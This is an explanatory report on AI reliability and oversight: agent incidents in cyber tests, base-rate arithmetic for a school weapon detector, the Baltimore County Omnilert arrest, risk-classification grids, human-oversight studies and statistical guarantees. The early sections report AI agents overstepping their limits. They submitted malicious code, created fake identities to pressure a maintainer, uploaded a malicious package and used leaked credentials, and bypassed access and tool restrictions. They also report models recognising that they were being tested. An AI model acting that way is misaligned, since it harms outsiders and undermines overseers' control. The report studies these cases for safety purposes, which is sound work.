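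The gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in three of the seven models. Access to tools was also not the only difference between the two conditions, since the direct question required one answer and the exercise was a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to such tasks. Their experiment shows that a model's stated judgement is a poor guide to its actions, but not how much of the difference comes from being able to act. The researchers also did not ask the models in chat to carry out the attack, so the experiment does not measure how often the models would have refused.

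### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The incident happened in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models had to solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

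In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the public project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

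The agents could not have reached these people without the internet. But every run had internet access, and UK AISI found no unsanctioned actions in 112 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44. These differences suggest that the model mattered a lot, although the numbers are small.

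The test cannot show how much internet access or the missing classifiers contributed, because it had no matching runs without internet access or with the classifiers in place. The task may also have contributed. Some prompts contained an error that led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and UK AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

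Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of this kind, again without cyber classifiers. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main reason in its written reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
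| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight models had the same kind of simulated access, so access alone cannot explain the range from 0% to 60%, but it may explain some of the low figures. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles. With an easier route to the target, it might have attacked more often.

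Some of the differences may also come from how well the models recognized the test. Newer Anthropic models often suspected that somebody was testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. The newer models' low scores could therefore mean better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated.

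Anthropic's own evaluations had produced similar incidents. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four cases in which an agent was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

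Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Yet when it recreated such a situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both findings fit a simple formula:

chance of harm = chance that the agent tries × chance that the attempt gets through

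Better training makes an agent less likely to attempt harm, and cutting its connection to the outside brings the chance that an attempt harms outsiders close to zero. These two probabilities are not entirely independent, because an agent that sees an easy way to succeed may be more likely to try.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Most agents do not have hacking exercises to solve, so milder cases may say more about ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

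- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and considered the cases much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

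The cases show that a model can misuse fairly ordinary access. They do not show how often this happens, or whether another model would have done the same with the same tools, because a collection of incidents has no comparison group. The model needed access to submit the form, since in a chat window it could only have written text for somebody else to submit. With the link shorteners, by contrast, the designers had already restricted the agent's access, and the agent found a way around the restriction. A tool for reading web pages supplies inputs, but every request it sends is also an output that reaches somebody's server.

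*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Cutting web access is easier in a test than in a product, because a customer who wants an agent to book flights needs it to submit forms on real websites. The designer therefore has to decide which websites the agent can reach and what it can submit there.

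## Role and deployment context: the same classifier in different places

A designer needs to know how often a classifier's alerts will be right before connecting them to door locks or a police station. That depends on where the cameras are, even if the model stays the same.

### How often an alert is right

The imaginary weapon classifier flags 95% of clips that show a weapon and 0.1% of clips that don't. Suppose it processes a million clips from a quiet school, and only one shows a weapon. The model will probably flag that clip, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the others, so fewer than 0.1% of its alerts are correct. At the entrance to a courthouse, where visitors often bring pocket knives by mistake, 1,000 clips in a million might show a weapon. The model flags 950 of those and 999 of the rest, so nearly half of its alerts are correct.

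The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

share of alerts that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the sensitivity, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the base rate, the share of all clips that show a weapon.

| Clips with a weapon, per million | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
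| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 90.6% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 900 | 99.1% |

The last row could describe the film archive, if one in ten clips from its old westerns shows a gun. Its alerts are nearly always right, although a mistake there hardly matters. The school's alerts are the least reliable, and acting on a wrong one could do much more harm.

The maker's guarantee is true in every row. A head teacher who reads that the model is right about 99.9% of weapon-free clips could easily conclude that 99.9% of its alerts are right. That is a different claim, and at the school it is far from true. For half of the school's alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about a thousand times lower.

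The deployment context also determines how quickly false alarms arrive. A school that records 500 clips a day takes about 11 school years to reach a million clips, while a district with 40 such schools takes 50 days. In practice, alerts would also come in bursts, because an umbrella that stays in view for a minute can appear in several clips.

### What the alert sets off

Acting on every alert does more good than harm if the benefit of responding to a real weapon, divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm, is greater than

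number of false alarms / number of correct alerts

At the courthouse this ratio is about 1.05, so responding to alarms is justified if stopping a real weapon outweighs slightly more than one needless response. At the school the ratio is about 1,050. If the response is a guard looking at the clip for 30 seconds, that is still worthwhile, since 1,000 false alarms take about eight hours of the guard's time. If the response is armed police, there are about 1,000 needless encounters between police and pupils for every real weapon, and any of those encounters could go badly wrong.

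The school can do much better by having the guard check each alarm before it calls for a more expensive police response. Suppose the guard dismisses 99% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of real ones. For every million clips, the police would then get about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones. About one call in twelve would be right, compared with one in 1,050 without the guard.

This calculation assumes that the guard's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, though a phone held like a pistol might fool both. It also assumes that an alert goes no further once the guard dismisses it.

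### The Baltimore County case

On 20 October 2025, police handcuffed 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI gun detector flagged him. He had been eating Doritos while waiting for a ride home from football practice.

The security company Omnilert made the detector, which looks for firearms in footage from existing cameras (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). When an object scores above a threshold, Omnilert's staff review the images before anyone at the school system gets an alert. The school system's safety officials then validate or cancel the alert, and they are supposed to call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff get copies "for awareness purposes" (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*).

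That evening the alert went as follows.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school safety liaison from the police reviewed the images and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
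| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the students' lawsuit, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the students. The officers handcuffed and searched all four boys but found no weapons, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

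Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the detector had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as to the bag, according to the Banner. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Anyone doing this on a phone could miss the message about the cancellation. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff and police train twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody supplied attendance records.

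The review procedure produced the right answer within two minutes, but the alert still reached the police through someone who was only supposed to be kept informed. Each additional person who receives alerts creates another such route. Suppose a dozen people besides the reviewers receive each alert, and each has one chance in 10,000 of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police. The district could then expect one needless police response for roughly every 830 cancelled alerts. Baltimore County staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023.

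Information was also lost between the reviewers and the police. The reviewers knew that software had flagged an object and that they had dismissed it. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which could have come from an eyewitness. Officers might have approached with more doubt if they had known that the report came from a detector with a long record of false alarms. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

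The detector's record matches the base-rate arithmetic. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects its software had flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both percentages cover the same alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags required one. Matthews points out that the rest were not all errors, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

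According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. That number is hard to reconcile with the record of past alerts unless alerts with such high scores were right far more often than the others. A model trained on footage in which guns are common can produce scores that are much too high for a place where guns are rare. The principal would have learned more from seeing, under the picture, the share of past alerts that had needed the police.

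The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias. The Banner reports that the software detects objects and does not use race or gender. But a detector that does not use race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if it is worse at distinguishing a dark object from dark skin in poor light. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test of bias. Allen's grandfather still believes bias played a part, and he also doubts that the principal would have called the police about white students.

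Omnilert says its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and passed it on for human review. That may well be true in the narrow sense of reliability. The students sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, they want a court to stop the county from using the detector until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, none of which would change the model.

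Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over the opposite error. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville alleges that the system failed to detect the attacker's handgun, and that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit detection. No court has established these claims. If the system did miss the handgun, better review of alerts would not have helped, because the system produced no alert.

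### Three grids that combine role and severity

Before a school or a hospital gives a model a role, somebody has to decide how much evidence of its quality is enough. In defence, medical software and drug regulation, official schemes base that decision on two things: what the output does, and how bad the result of a mistake could be. (ISO/IEC TR 5469 uses only the first of these, along with the class of technology.)

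#### Military software

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts software into five control categories. The definitions here follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision, Change 1, as the current version.

Each combination of control category and severity has a criticality index, from 1, which requires the most work, to 5, which requires none. The last column gives the index for failures that could kill somebody.

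| Control category | What the software does | The weapon classifier in this role | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no assured chance for anyone to step in safely | A flag locks the doors at once | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | The guard relies on the screen to learn that a visitor is armed | 1 |
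| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, with several independent backups | The guard presses the button to lock the doors, and other checks would catch a missed weapon | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | The guard watches the entrance anyway and treats flags as hints | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | The archive labels its films | 5 |

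At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they no longer have to analyse the code, and at index 3 they no longer have to analyse the design either. At index 4 they only have to do safety testing. If a programme skips the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

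If the school's guard has six screens and nobody else is watching the door, a weapon the software misses goes unnoticed. That puts the system in category 2, with the same index as the automatic locks, even though software that only puts a picture on a screen seems to belong in category 4. Adding a person therefore reduces the required work only if that person could also prevent the accident without the software.

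The Department of Defense assesses software risk by how much control the software has, rather than how likely it is to fail, because the likelihood of failure is so hard to estimate. The maker of a trained classifier, however, can measure its error rates, but those rates hold only for footage like the test footage. Code analysis also suits classifiers badly, because engineers could check every line of the program that runs the model and learn almost nothing about when it will mistake an umbrella for a rifle.

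#### Medical software

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published its framework for software that is itself a medical device. The framework has four categories, and software in category IV has the greatest impact on patients.

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
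|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Output "drives" management if it guides the next step, for instance by picking out patients who show early signs of a disease. It "informs" management if it only adds to what the clinician knows and does not trigger any action soon.

Epic's sepsis model would probably be in category III, because sepsis can kill within hours, which makes the situation critical, and staff use the model's alerts to decide whom to examine next. The model would be in category II if a hospital only listed its score among a patient's other results, and in category IV if the hospital let the software order antibiotics by itself.

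A model's actual role can differ from its intended one. At Michigan, most of the patients that the original model flagged did not have sepsis. If nurses learned to ignore the alerts, the model would at most inform their decisions. If they were so busy that they examined only flagged patients, it would have more influence than its category suggests.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds to the 2014 framework. According to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory affairs, the final version reminds manufacturers to reconsider a product's risks as they update its software and warns them against using the document as a checklist.

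#### Evidence about drugs

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a similar scheme for AI models that companies use to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. This draft guidance defines a model's risk by two factors:

- **Model influence:** how much the model's evidence contributes to a decision, compared with other evidence.
- **Decision consequence:** how bad the result would be if the decision were wrong.

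One of the FDA's examples involves a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants a model to predict which participants in a trial have a low risk of the reaction and can go home after a dose, while the others stay in hospital for 24 hours. That choice would depend on the model alone, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant who has the reaction at home might die. The company would therefore need strong evidence that the model is credible. If a doctor also relied on a blood test that predicts the reaction, the model's influence would be lower and weaker evidence might be enough.

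The FDA's scheme is more flexible than the military one because companies match their evidence to the risk instead of following a prescribed list of tasks for each combination. It also makes explicit that a model's role depends on what other evidence people have, which the other two schemes leave partly hidden. The drawback is that companies have a reason to describe their models' influence as modest, and outsiders can't easily measure it.

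None of the three grids includes a base rate. The courthouse and the school would get the same category if their classifiers were connected to the police in the same way, even though an alert at the courthouse is about 500 times more likely to be right. The grids determine how much checking a system gets, and that checking would have to reveal the difference.

All three also classify the role that designers plan. Under the plan in Baltimore County, the principal's copy of the alert had almost no role.

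### Whether a person in the loop lowers the risk

Each of these schemes can have lighter requirements when a person makes the final decision, and EU law also gives some weight to human involvement. This assumes that the person will catch enough of the model's mistakes without adding too many new ones.

Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials remain free to overrule it, and some require that their involvement be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice, overrule good advice, and do not reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because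 an official who signs off on each case seems to provide protection and can be blamed for mistakes.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

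That average hides a large split:

| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. The AI helped people, but it was more accurate alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. The results probably differ because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

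These results support Green's first objection for tasks at which the AI outperforms the human, and undermine it for the rest. They concern average performance, though, and oversight may be worth having for other reasons. For example, a reviewer who lowers accuracy slightly but prevents the one mistake in a thousand that would kill somebody still reduces risk. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the AI probably now outperforms the human at more tasks.

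Goh and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, 25 with access to GPT-4 and 25 with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access could use the model as they liked, so the result does not show how well they would have done if somebody had trained them to use it or simply shown them its answer.

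#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other information should have led a person to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong, which is when a hospital would most need their judgment.

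A separate problem is that people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they get used to answering "no". In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

At the quiet school, only about one alert in 1,050 is for a real weapon. The guard protects pupils from false alarms but will sometimes dismiss a real weapon. If the guard dismissed 30% of the real weapons instead of 5%, the share that both the model and the guard caught would fall from about 90% to 67%. The guard could do better than that, because the model points to the suspicious object and the guard does not have to search for it, or worse, because weapons are far rarer at the school than the tools were in the experiment.

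Oversight may also weaken over time. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the doctors did lose some skill, they would also have become worse at noticing what the AI missed.

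### When oversight helps

Whether a reviewer reduces the number of mistakes depends on three quantities. Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes by mistake. Review reduces errors if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a model's mistakes and spoils 2% of its good answers. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 3.9%. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 2.4%. As models improve, a reviewer has to become more selective to avoid adding more errors than they remove. When some mistakes are much worse than others, each side of the inequality should also be multiplied by the average severity of the errors it counts.

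This explains why reviewing alerts can work so well in schools, despite the poor results in experiments. Nearly all of the alerts are wrong, so reviewers have many errors to correct and few correct alerts to dismiss by mistake. In Baltimore County, reviewers kept the vast majority of alerts from reaching the police. But they saw only what the software had flagged. For clips that the software passes, e is tiny, and c is zero because nobody reviews them. A school that worries about missed weapons needs another safeguard, such as a person at the entrance who does not rely on the software.

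People also review a model's output better when they have information the model lacks. A nurse can see that a flagged patient is sitting up and eating lunch, and a teacher may recognize a flagged weapon as the drama club's plastic sword. A reviewer who sees only the model's input and output has less to add and may repeat the model's mistake.

Using AI to set how much human attention each case gets can improve results. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, software scored each mammogram for its risk of cancer. Each scan then went to one radiologist, or to two if its score was among the highest, and the radiologists could see the software's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, with nearly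 the same false-positive rates (1.5% and 1.4%). The AI group also required 44% fewer readings. AI can therefore improve a system that people already run well, but the trial did not measure what the radiologists added to the software, because no group relied on the software alone.

The person also needs enough time to decide, and the decision has to take effect. The 737 MAX pilots had seconds to diagnose a fault in software they had not heard of. The reviewers in Baltimore County had enough time and reached the right decision, but the cancellation was only another message on a phone. If cancelling an alert had replaced the picture on everyone's screen with the word "cancelled", or if the precinct had checked with the safety office before sending officers, the same mistakes would probably not have led to four boys being handcuffed.

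Green goes further, arguing that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do so effectively. He also argues that the public should be able to review both the justification and the evidence. A school district could collect some of that evidence cheaply by mixing staged clips of realistic weapons into the alerts and counting how many its reviewers catch, as long as nothing in the test can reach the police.

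## What a guarantee about a narrow classifier promises

The maker of the weapon classifier guarantees a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on footage similar to its test footage. That guarantee is based on testing, one of four common ways to support a claim about a classifier.

| Kind of evidence | A claim it could support | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The classifier wrongly flags at most 1 in 1,000 weapon-free clips | The average over clips like the test clips |
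| Conformal prediction | The labels it returns include the right one 99% of the time | The average over clips like a set of labelled examples |
| Randomised smoothing | No change below a stated size alters the label of this frame | Every small change to one frame |
| Formal verification | Every input that meets this written condition gets an output that meets that one | Every input that meets the condition |

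Test results and conformal prediction support claims about averages, so the classifier can still get any particular clip wrong. Smoothing and verification support worst-case claims, which allow no exceptions but cover only the inputs they describe.

### Test results

Suppose a tester tries a classifier on 3,000 independent inputs and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be

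(1 − p)^3000

This is about 5% when p is 0.1%, and smaller when p is higher. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. For other tests with no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. A tester who always calculates bounds this way will set one too low at most one time in 20.

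A classifier that passes every trial in a test can still fail many times in use. The expected number of failures is the failure probability times the number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out. At a million uses a day, a classifier that passed all 3,000 of its trials could fail up to about 1,000 times a day. Lowering that bound to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure.

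For some systems, no feasible test is long enough to show that they are reliable enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers flight software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running ten copies at once would wait more than 100,000 years on average to see one failure.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies similar arithmetic to tests for harmful output. If a model responds harmlessly to 299 requests, a tester can be 95% confident that its harm rate is below 1%. The public test set AdvBench has 520 requests, which is more than enough. But if a tester starts out thinking that harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely, harmless responses to all 520 requests lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Kaur concludes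 that current test sets are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Using better attacks helps more than running a longer test. Suppose an attack would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. Kaur calculates that one failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 ordinary test requests. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model gives no evidence about which kind is being tested, however often it succeeds.

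All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand clips from one afternoon at one entrance are not independent, because the same people appear in many of them. The software must also stay the same after testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence supports a claim only about the version tested. A low average failure rate also does not show which cases fail, and the failures could all involve pupils with black umbrellas.

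### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, a classifier can return more than one label when it is unsure. The developer chooses how often the set of labels should include the right one, for example 90% of the time, and then:

1. sets aside some labelled examples that the model did not train on
2. scores the model's error on each one, for instance as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label
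3. sorts the scores and picks a cut-off, which for 999 examples is the 900th smallest score
4. has the classifier return, for each new input, every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off

The method assumes that the new input is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that all 1,000 were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the cut-off. The proof needs no other assumption, so the guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model produces larger, less useful sets.

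The 90% is an average over different sets of examples as well as over new inputs. With a particular set of 999 examples, the true figure will usually be between 88% and 92%.

Averages can also hide the failures that matter most. If one clip in 1,000 shows a weapon, a classifier that always returns only "no weapon" is right 99.9% of the time, so it would satisfy a 99% guarantee while missing every weapon. The developer can fix this by choosing separate cut-offs for clips with and without weapons, which gives a guarantee for each. The same approach works for day and night footage, as long as there are enough examples of both. But without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every possible clip unless it returns sets too large to be useful.

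Exchangeability fails under distribution shift, for instance if the examples come from one school and the new clips from another.

### Randomised smoothing

Changes too small for a person to notice can alter the label that a classifier gives an image. Randomised smoothing puts a provable limit on this. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that this label stays the same for any change to the image smaller than the radius

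R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- **σ** (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise.
- **p_A** is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label.
- **p_B** is the probability that it gets the runner-up.
- **Φ⁻¹** converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33.

With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies get the label "no weapon", the radius is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

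A radius of 1.16 is very small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An attacker who changed them all equally could change each by only 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-step scale. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Most of the changes that matter at a school entrance, such as rain, a new camera angle or a coat over part of a gun, are also outside it.

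More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius, because the system has to estimate p_A by sampling. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ.

The guarantee is also about stability rather than accuracy. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that labels every image "dog". No change to an image can alter the label, so the classifier is perfectly robust but useless.

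### Formal verification

Verification techniques check whether a network has a stated property, and can provide either a mathematical proof or an input that breaks it, as Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, explain. Many verifiers work with ranges of inputs instead of single ones. Suppose a neuron computes

max(0, 2x − y)

where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0 and 0.2. Its output must be between 0.6 and 1.2. The verifier passes such ranges from layer to layer until it has one for the final output. If everything in that range satisfies the property, the proof is complete.

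The ranges can be wider than they need to be. If two neurons both output x, subtracting one from the other always gives 0. But a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range, say 0.4 to 0.6, computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference, and may fail to prove something true. Exact methods avoid this by dividing the problem into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2018, verifiers either handled only small networks or gave approximate answers, though tools have improved since then.

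The property to be proved has to be written in terms of the numbers that enter and leave the network, and faster tools do not solve the problem of writing it. For a controller that takes in distances and speeds, an engineer can require braking whenever an obstacle is closer than ten metres. But nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a weapon. A verifier could prove more modest properties of the weapon classifier, such as that making a particular frame up to 5% brighter would not change its label.

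The proof covers only the network, so a network can satisfy its written properties and still fail when it steers an aircraft. The proof may also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round their results.

### When something searches for inputs that pass

An average error rate can mislead when an attacker chooses the inputs, or when part of the system searches for the inputs that score best. Suppose a safety classifier checks a million candidate sales messages for fraud. 1% of the messages are fraudulent, and the classifier misses 1% of those. If it has no false alarms, it passes 990,000 honest messages and 100 fraudulent ones, so only about 0.01% of what passes is harmful.

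A company that sent one of these messages at random would have about one chance in 9,900 of committing fraud. But it would probably use another model to pick the message with the highest predicted sales, and lies can sell well. Suppose that all 100 fraudulent messages would outsell every honest one. If the second model ranks them correctly and chooses the best of N messages that passed, the chance of fraud is about

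1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N

| Messages compared (N) | Chance that the chosen one is fraudulent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If failures do occur at that rate, a search through 30,000 candidates has a 95% chance of finding one. A test without failures therefore gives little protection against a search as large as the test.

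Worst-case guarantees are more reliable under adversarial search. If a label is certified, no change to the input within the certified radius can alter it, but a larger change still might.

### Over-optimising a learned score

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use these models' scores to train language models or to choose the best of several answers.

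Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a search pushes such a score too far. Human judgements were too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people, and smaller ones learned from its choices. The researchers generated n answers, picked the one that a small model scored highest, and checked its score from the large model. As n grew, this "true" score rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

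true score = d × (α − β × d)

d = √(ln n − (n − 1) / n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that benefit. Selection works best at d = α / 2β. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The formula was derived from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

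Random error alone would not produce this fall. If each score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, then

expected true gain = predicted gain × V_true / (V_true + V_error)

where V_true and V_error are the variances of the quality and the error. With equal variances, selection would deliver half the improvement it seemed to, but it would never make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that something else was going on, such as errors with a different distribution. If the errors include more extreme values, the highest scores can come mostly from errors.

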